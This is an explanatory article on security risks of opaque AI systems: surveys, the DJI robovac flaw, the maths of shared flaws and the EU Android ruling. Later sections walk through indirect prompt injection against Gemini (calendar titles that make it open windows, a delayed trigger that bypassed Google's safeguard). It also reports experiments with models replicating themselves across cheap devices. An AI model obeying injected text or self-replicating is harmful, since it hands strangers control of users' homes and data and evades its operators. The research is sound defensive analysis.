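# Cyber security of AI systems that people rely on but cannot see into

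## What it means for an AI system to be opaque, and why that matters for security

Cyber security is the protection of computer systems against deliberate interference, and AI has widened what there is to protect. Companies build machine-learning models (programs whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote) into phones, home devices and industrial controllers. The people who depend on these products often cannot tell that a model is inside, who made it or when it last changed. A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out such things. Opacity matters for security because a person who cannot see into a system may also be unable to see that somebody else has broken into it. This differs from the older worry about opacity in the ethics of AI, where the stock example is a bank's computer that turns down a credit application without giving a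 reason.

### The parts of an AI system

A voice assistant in a flat might read the resident's messages aloud, switch on a heater and open a motorised window. Its core is a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

Suppose the resident asks whether she has any new messages. A microphone picks up her voice, and software turns the speech into text and sends it to a server. Another program there assembles the prompt, which is the full text the model will work on. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the resident's question, and the messages, which the program has fetched from her account. The model then produces an answer, and its output may also include a command for a tool, such as the one that opens the window. Ordinary software passes that command to the window's motor.

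Here, "AI system" means the model together with the data, instructions, software, connections and devices through which people use it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a similarly wide definition. It includes the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying it, and the surrounding software, including any access to private data or to tools that act on the world. The wide definition matters because an attacker need not touch the model and could instead open the window with a stolen password to the resident's account.

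The assistant's supplier creates or adapts the model or the product. The operator runs it for others; in the flat, this might be a heating company. One firm can be both supplier and operator. The resident uses the assistant, and a regulator is supposed to oversee all of them. The first three roles follow ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, which calls them developers, system operators and end-users.

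### What an attacker can do to it

Security engineers sort the harm by three properties, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), gives the standard NIST wording, most of which applies to the flat. Confidentiality means that only authorised people get access to information. A stranger who makes the assistant forward the resident's messages breaches it, and so does one who learns from the heating schedule that she is away. Availability means timely and reliable access. If the assistant stops answering in January and the heater has no other switch, the resident loses her heating as well as the assistant.

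The glossary defines integrity as guarding information against improper modification or destruction. That definition needs to be broader for AI systems, because an attacker can open the window without altering any stored files, by getting the model to issue a command that the resident never wanted. Vassilev and colleagues cover this case by defining an integrity violation as forcing an AI system to perform against its intended objectives and produce outputs that serve the attacker's objectives.

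Three kinds of attack matter most for what follows. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content the assistant reads, such as a message, and the assistant follows them as if they came from the resident. Researchers have used this method to open windows through Google's Gemini assistant. In data poisoning, the attacker adds harmful examples to the model's training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. For instance, an odd phrase in a message could make the assistant switch the heater off.

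### Five kinds of opacity

In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so calling a system opaque requires saying to whom. He distinguishes three depths. Opacity is shallow when the users don't understand the system but the institution that runs it could explain it if it chose. It is standard, the familiar "black box", when the experts don't understand the system either, and deep when no expert could ever remove the opacity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is mainly about soldiers, makes the related point that a system can be understandable in principle and still opaque in practice to a user who lacks the skills to question it.

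For security, it is more useful to classify opacity by which fact is missing than by depth, because a missing list of ingredients and a missing incident report expose different people and call for different remedies. Sorting by depth is sensible when the aim is to hold somebody responsible for a decision. The five kinds in the table are this reference's own classification, and other writers divide the subject differently. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes six forms, including proprietary opacity, where a company chooses to conceal information, and regulatory opacity, where standards committees turn legal words such as "fairness" into engineering specifications.

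| Kind of opacity | What the person cannot find out | Who is usually in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Whether the product contains AI at all | The resident, and sometimes the operator |
| Composition | Which models, data, software and suppliers make it up | The resident, the operator and the regulator; often the supplier too, for parts it bought in |
| Behaviour | Why it produced this output and not another | Everyone, including the supplier |
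| Change | When somebody altered the model, its instructions or its connections | The resident and often the operator |
| Incident | Whether somebody has attacked it | The resident and the regulator; the supplier too, if the attack left no trace |

The easiest kind of opacity to picture is when people don't know that AI is present. An update to the heater's app adds a language model that summarises messages, but the resident sees the same buttons as before. She has no reason to think that the wording of a message could now affect her heating. Firms can also be unaware that they use AI. The consultancy Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University interviewed five client organisations in insurance, banking and media for the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024). Some were unaware that their own operations used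 AI, and the rest knew about the risks but lacked the expertise to assess them. These five interviews, from early in the AI boom, show that such gaps in knowledge exist but not how common they are.

A heating company may know that it sells an AI assistant but not know what is in it, because its supplier licensed the model from another firm that never described the training data. If someone later finds a flaw in that model, the company cannot tell whether its customers are affected. An inventory of components is the obvious remedy. ETSI requires operators who use a poorly documented model to justify the choice in writing and share that document with end-users, which suggests that it expects such models to stay in use.

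Published models show why knowing what a system is made of should be kept separate from understanding its behaviour. Anyone can download one, look up who released it and use a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) to check that the copy is genuine. None of this explains why the model acts on one message and ignores another, and nobody, including its makers, can fully explain what it does. The hash does not rule out a backdoor either, because it shows only that the file is the one the publisher released, and the publisher may have been careless or may be the attacker.

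The supplier could rewrite the assistant's system prompt overnight so that it no longer asks for confirmation before opening the window. The model file would stay the same, as would any list of components that left out the system prompt. The resident may learn of the change only when the window opens without her confirmation, if she learns of it at all. ETSI obliges operators to tell end-users before they update a model and to inform them of security-relevant updates, but it lets developers decide whether users may see the log of changes to the system prompt. Whether the resident is told therefore depends largely on whether the supplier considers the missing confirmation question a security matter.

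Suppose the window is open in the morning. A relative may have asked for it, the new instructions may have a bug, or a stranger's message may have carried a command, and the resident cannot tell which. The supplier may be able to tell if it logs what the model read and did. The regulator may know only what the supplier reports. In some cases nobody knows. ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", and Vassilev and colleagues include difficulty of detection in their definition of a trojan, a term they use more or less interchangeably with "backdoor".

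### Secrecy, complexity and insecurity

Opacity and secrecy are different. Secrecy means that somebody who knows something chooses not to tell. It causes a great deal of opacity, the sort that Müller calls shallow, but the published model is opaque even though its makers withhold nothing. A supplier can also keep its code secret and still tell the resident that the assistant runs on AI, when it changes and whether anyone has attacked it.

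Opacity is different from complexity. A sealed thermostat that runs on three lines of code is opaque to a resident who cannot open it, but an engineer who can will easily understand it. A large system with good records may be less opaque to its operator than a small one with none.

Confusing opacity with insecurity does more harm, because it leads people to expect disclosure alone to make a system safe. Imagine that one company publishes everything about its assistant, including the training data and the system prompt, and lets it open the window in response to anything it reads. Anyone who can send the resident a message can attack this assistant, even though its workings are public. Another company sells a closed product that the resident knows nothing about, but its software never lets the model control the window while it is handling messages from strangers, so an attacker who fools it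 gains very little. The difference lies in the tools. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that once a model can call tools, developers should assume that a successful injection could do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them.

### The argument in four premises

Opacity does not open any windows by itself, then, and the claim that it makes attacks on AI more dangerous needs an argument. The argument has four premises:

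1. People depend on AI systems that they cannot inspect.
2. Attackers can interfere with these systems in ways that ordinary security does not stop.
3. Opacity makes attacks harder to prevent, to notice and to repair.
4. Reliance makes a successful attack costlier.

In the NIST usage that Vassilev and colleagues adopt, risk is a measure of both how far an event threatens something and how severe the outcome would be. Premises 1 and 2 are the basis for worrying at all, while premise 3 bears mostly on the threat and premise 4 on the severity. If premise 3 were false, attacks on AI would still be a serious problem, but opacity would not be the reason, and the money suppliers spend on disclosure might do more good if it went towards limiting what the assistant can do.

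Premise 1 concerns both people's dependence on AI and their ignorance of which products contain it. A resident who turns a dial on the heater whenever the assistant fails uses AI without relying on it. Evidence against the premise would include surveys in which most people correctly identified which of their products contain AI, or usage records showing that people switched off AI features without losing anything they needed.

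The best case for premise 2 is David C's comparison with SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old in which somebody types a database command into a form on a web page. Programmers can stop it outright with parameterised queries: they hand the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. An LLM has no such separation. Instructions and messages arrive as one run of text, and the model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark the data as data or try to detect attempts, and each of these lowers the odds. But all of them lay a distinction over a technology that does not contain it, which is why David C thinks that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. (The post recommends conventional limits on what the system can do, so "ordinary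 security" may fail to stop the injection and still contain the damage.)

A defence inside the model that withstood attackers who knew about it and adapted to it would refute much of this argument. Premise 2 could also be true but matter little, if nearly all real intrusions came through stolen passwords and unpatched software. The assessment for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology labels each weakness by whether it arises from AI, ordinary software or either. By a count of its tables, 11 of the 32 weaknesses arise from AI alone, six from software alone and 15 from either. Some of the labels are odd (insider threats appear under AI alone), and the assessors declined to rank the weaknesses, so the count doesn't show which ones attackers use.

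The argument depends most on premise 3, which has less support than the others. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, an EU training text for data protection professionals, states that the complexity and opacity of many models make it difficult to understand their vulnerabilities fully. This is plausible, but the text does not measure the effect. Opacity also hinders attackers, and if it hinders them more than it hinders defenders, it protects the system. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by what the attacker knows, separating white-box attacks, where the attacker can see the model's internals, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can only submit queries and observe the outputs.

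Information that helps defenders prevent attacks, notice them or repair the damage may also not help with all three. An inventory would tell the heating company which customers to warn about a flawed model, but it would not help anyone notice an attack in progress. A fair test would compare similar systems, some with component lists, change notices and incident reports and some without. If the defenders of the documented systems caught no more attacks and repaired the damage no faster, there would be reason to doubt premise 3.

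Premise 4 is nearly a truism in the flat, where the more of the heating the assistant runs, the worse the night will be when somebody disables it. But people who rely heavily on a system sometimes prepare for its failure by keeping a manual switch or paying for a fail-safe, a mechanism that returns a process to a safe state or to conventional control when the AI fails. If the systems people rely on most also had the best fallbacks, a successful attack on one of them might do less harm than an attack on a minor gadget with no backup. Incident records could be used to check this if they included how long people went without the service and what they used in the meantime, as well as how the attacker got in.

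## Reliance on AI that people do not see, and on a few suppliers

Almost every adult in the United States uses a product with AI in it each week, but only about a third say they do when asked. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports these results from a web survey of nearly 4,000 adults, which the polling company Gallup (2025) conducted between 26 November and 4 December 2024 and released in January. The results are directly relevant to premise 1, that people depend on AI systems they cannot inspect.

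Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence" and asked whether people had used any AI-enabled product in the past seven days. Of those who answered, 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% weren't sure. Gallup then asked about six kinds of product: voice assistants, navigation, weather forecasts, social media, streaming and online shopping. In the past week, 99% had used at least one of them and 83% had used at least four. Even among people who had said they used no AI, half had used five or six. Only 23% of people aged 65 and over said they had used AI, against 46% of those under 30, which may mean that older people use AI less or that they recognise it less.

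The gap is partly due to Gallup's definition, which counted anyone who had checked a weather forecast as a user of AI. People who answered "no" may only have meant that they hadn't asked a machine for anything that week. An attacker also has little to gain from a weather app. Voice assistants are a better test, because they listen, read things out and sometimes control other devices. According to Maese, 71% of people who said they had used AI had used a voice assistant, as had 35% of those who said they had not and 47% of those who were unsure. Weighted by the size of each group, these shares imply that about 24% of all adults had used a voice assistant that week without saying they had used AI, which is nearly half of all voice assistant users.

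People are better at recognizing AI when the pollster gives them examples to judge. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, an older US survey, found that many Americans were aware of common uses of AI, though fewer could identify all six uses it asked about. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, cites another Pew survey in which 57% of US adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, while only 33% had ever used a chatbot. At least 24% of adults must therefore have noticed AI in something other than a chatbot. Brookings also cites a 2025 survey by the pollster YouGov, in which 56% of adults used AI tools and 28% did so weekly. The two weekly figures, 57% and 28%, are for what sounds like much the same habit, so the wording of the question evidently matters a lot, and Gallup's 64% who "don't realize" is not a precise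 measure of ignorance.

None of these surveys measures how much people depend on AI. They count using a film recommender and using a navigation app equally, although a navigation failure in a strange city at night may do more harm than a bad film recommendation. To find out who relies on AI, a pollster would have to ask what people did the last time it stopped working. The surveys also cover only opacity of presence, where people do not know that a product contains AI. Labelling such products would fix that kind of opacity but no other.

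### AI that arrives by default

One reason people fail to notice AI is that they never chose to use it. Someone who searches the web just as they did five years ago now gets an answer written by a model. *Most Adults Use AI Without Realizing, But True Power Remains Untapped* (2025), a blog post from July, describes a US poll in which six in ten adults said they used AI at least sometimes to find information online. The post points out that the true share may be higher, because many search engines now add AI-generated summaries automatically. An anonymous blog is a poor source for poll figures, but anyone can check the point about summaries by running a search.

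Default activation affects security in two ways. Installing an assistant gives people at least one chance to ask what it can read and do, which they don't get when a supplier adds one to an app they already use. The supplier can also turn the feature on for all its customers at once, which exposes them all to any weakness in it at the same time.

AI models often run on the supplier's servers, so the supplier can change a model that people have become used to without touching their devices. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people so heavily. Users noticed that change because it altered the tone of every conversation. A change that made the model slightly more likely to follow instructions hidden in an email would have been much harder for them to notice.

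### What the Android decision opens

People who don't choose their AI tend to get it from whoever made their phone. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cites the European Commission's estimate that roughly 60% of mobile users in Europe use an Android device. Google controls Android and makes Gemini, the assistant that comes with it. Until this year, rival assistants had only partial access to the functions that make an assistant useful.

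The European Commission moved to change this on 16 July 2026. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* page gives the legal basis as Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the conduct of the largest online platforms. The article requires Google to give other developers free and effective interoperability with the hardware and software features that Android controls, which means that a rival's assistant can use those features too. Google has had to comply since 7 March 2024. According to the Commission's press release, a specification decision clarifies how a company must carry out such a duty. This one covers 11 Android features relevant to AI services.

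BTW Media, a technology news site, lists four of the things that Google must open to rivals on terms comparable with Gemini's:

- voice activation, so that the resident can wake another company's assistant by speaking to it;
- device context, meaning information about what is going on in the phone;
- actions across apps, such as writing a message in one app after reading an appointment in another;
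- models that run on the phone itself, without a trip to a server.

Most of the changes are due in Android 18 by 1 August 2027. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, examined the April draft of the measures and judged that these kinds of access points determine whether an assistant can work effectively on an Android phone. When the Commission asked for comments on that draft, its stated concern was competition between AI services, but the measures also affect security indirectly.

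The Commission's July version gives Google more leeway than its April draft. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis from Wolters Kluwer, compares the two and finds that five features are now "restricted", so a rival must obtain certification under a scheme that Google runs. (The analysis counts 12 surviving features, where the Commission counts 11.) It objects that this gives back to Google discretion that the draft had taken away. There is a good security reason for some check, since a criminal could publish an assistant that reads the screen and acts in other apps. It is less clear that Google should run the check, because its own assistant competes with those of the applicants.

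If the decision works, Europeans will use a wider range of assistants, and a flaw in any one of them will expose fewer people. But the assistants will all still reach the phone through the same Android functions, and any that use the same on-device model will also share its weaknesses. A choice of assistants also does little to reduce opacity, because the resident would be replacing one product she can't see into with another.

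### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

A flaw in a shared service exposes every product that relies on it. In February 2026, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner showed this by remotely accessing thousands of them. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, had bought a Romo, made by the Chinese drone company DJI. In The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor, this man remotely accessed thousands of them*, he explains that he wanted to steer it with a PlayStation controller because it sounded fun. The robot communicates with its owner's phone through DJI's servers, so he used Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, to work out how the DJI app communicated with them. He then wrote his own app and connected it to the servers with the security token that proved he owned his robot.

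About 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries responded to commands from a hobby coder. Fortune (2026) reports that he could open their live camera feeds, switch on their microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He could also drive them, and he told The Verge that he had tested the camera and microphone access with a friend. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*, he needed only a 14-digit serial number to find a Verge journalist's robot. He could see that it was cleaning the living room with its battery at 80% and, from another country, he produced an accurate map of the house.

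The cause was an ordinary flaw in access control. DJI's devices exchange messages through a program called a broker. Each robot posts its data under named topics, and the broker passes the data to the apps that have subscribed to them. A broker should check who is connecting (authentication) and which topics that person may read (authorisation). DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, explains that DJI's broker had no access controls on topics, so any logged-in customer could subscribe to everybody's. Azdoufal did not break a password or forge anything, because the server gave his genuine token too much access.

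Azdoufal took the flaw to The Verge, which contacted DJI. *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, in Popular Science, reports that DJI told the magazine it had "resolved" the issue. *DJI Vacuum Vulnerability Gave One Researcher Access to 7,000 Home Robots Worldwide*, a Particle.news summary, reports that DJI says it identified the problem in late January and patched its servers, where the flaw was, in early February. These accounts don't settle whether DJI knew of the flaw before Azdoufal did.

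Popular Science notes that someone with worse intentions could have used the robots for surveillance without the owners ever knowing. This is an example of incident opacity, since a vacuum that is streaming its camera to a stranger looks no different from any other. The case also gives premise 3 a little support. Someone found the flaw by inspecting a system that DJI had not invited him to inspect. Ordinary customers, who have neither the skill nor the wish to reverse-engineer a household appliance, would have gone on trusting it. But one lucky discovery can't show how often outsiders find such flaws before criminals do.

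### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

A single flaw shared by 7,000 homes is more worrying than a different flaw in each home. The average yearly damage may be the same, but damage in a bad year can rise further above that average when the homes share a flaw.

If each of a million homes has a 1% chance of a break-in through its AI assistant during a year, the expected number of compromised homes is 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000. If the risks are also independent, meaning that a break-in at one home doesn't make a break-in at another more likely, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is √(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of homes and p is the risk to each. Here it is √9,900, or about 100. The total would then fall between roughly 9,800 and 10,200 in 95 years out of 100, so an insurer could plan for it with little uncertainty.

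Now suppose that all million homes use one assistant, and that each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw that opens every one of them. The expected number is still 10,000, but in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the remaining year the attacker can get into all million homes. The standard deviation is now about 99,500, a thousand times larger than before.

Dividing the homes among ten suppliers, each with 100,000 customers and its own independent 1% risk, gives something in between:

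| Arrangement | Expected homes exposed | Standard deviation | Chance of exposing 100,000 homes or more | Chance of exposing all million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million independent risks | 10,000 | about 100 | practically zero | practically zero |
| Ten independent suppliers | 10,000 | about 31,000 | about 9.6% | practically zero |
| One supplier | 10,000 | about 99,500 | 1% | 1% |

Having ten suppliers instead of one makes a large incident more likely, because it can start in ten places, but nearly rules out an incident that affects everyone. This protection disappears if all ten license the same model or rent the same cloud service, and customers may have no way of knowing this because they cannot see what the products are built from.

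Even a weak correlation between losses makes the insurer's total hard to predict. Let ρ be the correlation between the losses of any two homes, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that either both homes are lost or neither is. The standard deviation of the number of homes lost is then √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). For a million homes, a ρ of only 0.01 raises it from about 100 homes to nearly 10,000, as large as the expected total, because the small risk that the homes share does not average out.

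The bigger swings matter only if harm grows faster than the number of victims, which it often does. If ten thousand households lose heating, they can call out engineers or stay with relatives, but there aren't enough engineers for a million. If an attacker switched on a million two-kilowatt heaters at once, they would draw two gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors, and the harm would spread to people who have never owned an AI assistant.

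The calculation also makes small suppliers look better than they are, because it gives every supplier the same 1% risk of a flaw. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard and Toronto, told Scripps News in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that phones and computers are as secure as they are because Apple, Google and Microsoft employ dedicated teams to design and patch them. If such a team cut the risk of a shared flaw from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of exposed homes would fall from 10,000 to 1,000, and a customer who cared only about her own home would be safer buying from the large supplier. The remaining 0.1% chance that every home is exposed at once would concern the government more than her. A single supplier can also fix a shared flaw in every home at once, as DJI did, whereas ten thousand unrelated flaws would each need a separate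 repair.

### Is the danger AI, or just the connection?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that it has nothing to do with AI. DJI's servers failed to check permissions, a programming mistake much older than robot vacuums, and a remote-controlled camera on wheels with the same flaw would have exposed the same living rooms.

Past attacks support the sceptic's view. In 2016 a piece of malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. It joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that an attacker can command together. Attackers used Mirai botnets to flood servers with traffic, and in October 2016 one of these floods made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites hard to reach for hours. Mirai did not need AI, either in the devices or in the attack. Makers of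 cheap electronics have learnt little since. Scripps News describes a recent botnet called Kimwolf that infected more than two million devices, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes. Schneier thinks AI increases the speed and scale of such attacks but does not create a new kind of risk.

Most intruders have so far got into people's homes because devices are connected, so passwords and patches are the place to start for reducing camera hijackings next year. AI changes what an intruder finds once inside. A hijacked camera shows a room, but an assistant with the access described in the Android decision can see what is happening on a phone and act in other apps. An authorisation error as ordinary as DJI's would therefore expose far more. AI in heavy industrial equipment raises the same problem. An assistant is also exposed to indirect prompt injection, which can work even when the permissions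 contain no error.

AI also helps attackers get past differences between devices. In *Hackers' new weapon could soon hide in your smart home* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineering professor at the University of Toronto, explains that older worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, exploited one specific flaw and could spread only to machines that had it. His team published research in June showing that AI can power a worm that adapts its attack to each device it reaches. If that works outside the laboratory, it undermines the reassuring top row of the table. A million homes with different weaknesses are safe from a common disaster only while no single attacker can exploit them all, and an adaptable worm would raise the correlation between homes that have no component in common.

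### Anthropic's warning about cheap devices

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* on 12 October 2026. In it, Zhou and Freeman (2026) write that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. A worm of this sort would carry or download a model and run it on the hijacked devices, so closing an account or a data centre would not stop it.

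Their experiments support parts of this story. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The team also showed, as Scripps News reports, that 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each could together run a model at well under one word per second. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. Only a far larger model, GLM-5.2, reliably completed the whole sequence on a sealed-off network of eight simulated devices, reaching all eight in four of five trials.

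These results fall well short of a worm spreading through real household devices. The researchers had left the simulated devices without password protection, which made them easy to break into. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* highlights a larger limitation. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server, from which it installed a much smaller model on each target rather than copying itself. No model that fits on the devices can yet carry out the attack. Zhou and Freeman extrapolate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, but a model that matches it on the simplified test could still fail against a device with a decent password.

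Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP in *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that Anthropic's findings matched similar recent work, although nobody had independently verified them, and that people using AI to sharpen their own attacks are the bigger threat for now. Anthropic's researchers called their estimate of how fast and how far such a worm could spread rough, since they based it on one type of gadget and one past botnet. Cheap devices have been easy to break into for years, and many have escaped because they weren't worth a human attacker's time. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) quotes Anthropic's suggestion that lightweight agents may be much more willing than people to put in the work, which seems to be the argument that is hardest to dismiss.

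Such a worm would spread slowly at first, with the number of infected devices doubling over days. If the number doubled every three days and the worm met no resistance, it would take 21 doublings, or nine weeks, to grow from one TV box to more than the two million devices that Kimwolf infected. Nine weeks is a long time for defenders who know what is happening, but the owner of the box may notice only that films take longer to load, and the firm that made it may have gone out of business. Schneier says that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one, which works only for people who know that they need to.

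## Taking over a home assistant through the messages it reads

Mirai broke into home devices by guessing their factory-set passwords. An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection needs no password, because the assistant already has permission to open the windows and routinely reads text written by strangers. Researchers have shown this most fully on Google's Gemini. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how calendar invitations made it open windows and switch on a boiler. After Google fixed the flaws, Yair, who works for the security firm SafeBreach, got Gemini to open windows again by sending messages to the phone (*Gemini's Secret Affair*, SafeBreach, 2026). Both studies are evidence for premise 2, that attackers can interfere with AI systems in ways ordinary security does not stop, and the second also has some bearing on premise 3.

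### How an invitation becomes a command

An indirect prompt injection typically involves three parties, according to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026): a user with a legitimate task, an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions) and an outside source that the agent consults along the way. The attacker writes part of that source and never has to speak to the agent. The paper credits early work by Greshake and colleagues, from 2023, with demonstrating the threat. In the resident's flat, an attack would go like this:

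1. The attacker sends the resident a calendar invitation whose title contains instructions for her assistant.
2. Her calendar adds the event. She may never look at it.
3. She asks the assistant what she has on this week.
4. The assistant fetches her events and places their titles in the model's context, the text the model works on, next to her question and the developer's instructions.
5. The model predicts what should come next from all of this text, and may treat the title as an instruction instead of as information.
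6. The model outputs a command for the window, and ordinary software carries it out.

The attack succeeds or fails at the fifth step, because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, as David C points out. The sixth step makes the failure dangerous. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that injected text can steer an agent without violating its access controls. The command comes from the resident's account, through an assistant she installed, to a window she connected to it, so every permission check passes. DJI's server let a customer into other people's vacuum cleaners because it failed to check his permissions, but here the software can check everything correctly and still do what a stranger wants. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because the attacker tricks it into using powers that he lacks.

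Google had tried to limit what one piece of text could set off. Inside Gemini, a model called the orchestrator talks to the user, plans the task and calls separate agents for the calendar, email, files and home devices. Only the orchestrator may start an agent, and each agent passes on its output but not the rest of its working text. But the calendar agent's output is the list of events, including their titles, so the attacker's text still reached the orchestrator, which can start the home agent.

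Another safeguard stopped injected text from immediately triggering an unrelated agent. The researchers got round it with an instruction that took effect later, when the user said something ordinary such as "thanks". By then the latest message came from the user, so the action no longer directly followed the injected text. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had first demonstrated this kind of delay on Gemini in February 2024, according to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025).

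### Fourteen attacks in five classes

Nassi and colleagues attacked Gemini on the web, Gemini's mobile app and Google Assistant. They wrote their instructions in plain English and put them in calendar titles, email subjects and the names of shared documents. The table lists their 14 attacks and the risk rating they assigned to each.

| Class | What happens | Attacks and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
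| Short-term context poisoning | The injected text changes what the assistant says during one conversation | Abusive output (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The text enters the facts that the assistant keeps about the user between conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text misuses one of its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
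| Automatic agent invocation | Text that one agent read sets off a different agent | Opening windows (critical), switching on a boiler (high), switching lights on or off (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | The assistant opens other apps on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), stealing emails (critical), spreading a worm (critical) |

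The attacks in the last class reach furthest because they go beyond the assistant and use the permissions of the phone's other apps. In one, the user thanked Gemini for reading out his events, and the phone opened Zoom and began streaming video of him to the attacker's meeting. In another, Gemini added the titles of six of the user's meetings to a web address, and when the browser opened the address, it sent the titles to a server the researchers controlled.

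The paper describes no separate experiment for three of the 14 attacks. It infers that phishing is possible from the spam attack, since a link to a crowdfunding page could as easily lead to a fake login page. For disinformation, it relies on Rehberger's earlier work. It extrapolates the worm from the email theft. The worm would collect the victim's contacts and send each of them the same message. Unlike the adaptive worm that Papernot's team built, it would not need to break into any device.

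The paper's headline result is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Counting the ratings in the text gives 10 out of 14, or 71%. The published figure is consistent with 11 out of 15, which would mean counting the Zoom attack twice. The paper's summary table does list that attack twice, once for invitations and once for emails. This discrepancy is trivial and matters less than what the ratings measure.

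### Scoring the risk of an open window

Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for the cyber security of cars. They rate each attack's likelihood and impact, then look up the combination in a grid.

The likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy). An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", 1.8 up to 2.4 as "likely", 1.2 up to 1.8 as "moderately likely" and 0.6 up to 1.2 as "unlikely". The middle column below is a plausible first estimate for an invitation that makes the assistant open a window. The last column follows the paper's description of its attacks.

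| Factor | Why it scores as it does | First estimate | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone is enough | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 3 for a layman, 2 for someone with a computing degree | 3 | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | The attacker can strike at any time | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | The attacker needs the victim's email address | 2 | 2 |
| Preparation time | Less than a day | 3 | 3 |
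| User interaction | The victim makes a common request, such as asking about meetings | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 2.67 | 2.5 |

Both averages fall in the "very likely" range and differ only in how much skill the attacker needs. The researchers were less cautious about that skill when they spoke to Wired than in their paper, saying that pretty much anyone could write such a prompt.

The impact is the worst of four ratings, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. Opening the window costs nothing, and the resident can easily close it again. The paper rates the safety impact as severe because a burglar could climb in. In the grid, a severe impact and a "very likely" attack make a "very high" risk. But the paper rates the privacy impact as critical because somebody could photograph the resident at home, and this raises the overall risk to "critical". Wired's description of the demonstration may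 explain why the privacy rating is worse than the safety rating. In the Tel Aviv flat, the attack moved smart shutters over four living-room and kitchen windows. Rolling up a shutter exposes the people inside, but it does not let anyone in if the window behind it is shut.

The word "likely" is misleading. The six scores measure how easy an attack is, so an attack that nobody has attempted can be rated "very likely". Averaging the scores also hides obstacles. Suppose the attacker needed to know how Google had built the assistant, which would score 0 for knowledge. The average would fall from 2.5 to 2.17, still "likely", although hardly anyone outside Google could carry out the attack. The researchers also chose which attacks to analyse, so their 73% means that most of the attacks they picked are easy and could do real harm, not that 73% of users will suffer one.

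Nassi and colleagues then rescored the attacks for an assistant with five defences that they propose. Some of these are simple rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action prompted by outside text. The researchers assume that an attacker would now need expert knowledge of AI, a cluster of graphics processors, details of the defences and several months. The six scores become 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which average 1.17, or "unlikely". The risk from the window attack drops from critical to medium, and all 14 attacks are now rated between very low and medium.

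That is an estimate, as the researchers did not build the defences and test attacks against them. It is also close to the threshold for "high". If an attacker could prepare in under a month, the preparation score would rise from 0 to 1, which would raise the average to 1.33 and return the window to "high".

### What Google changed

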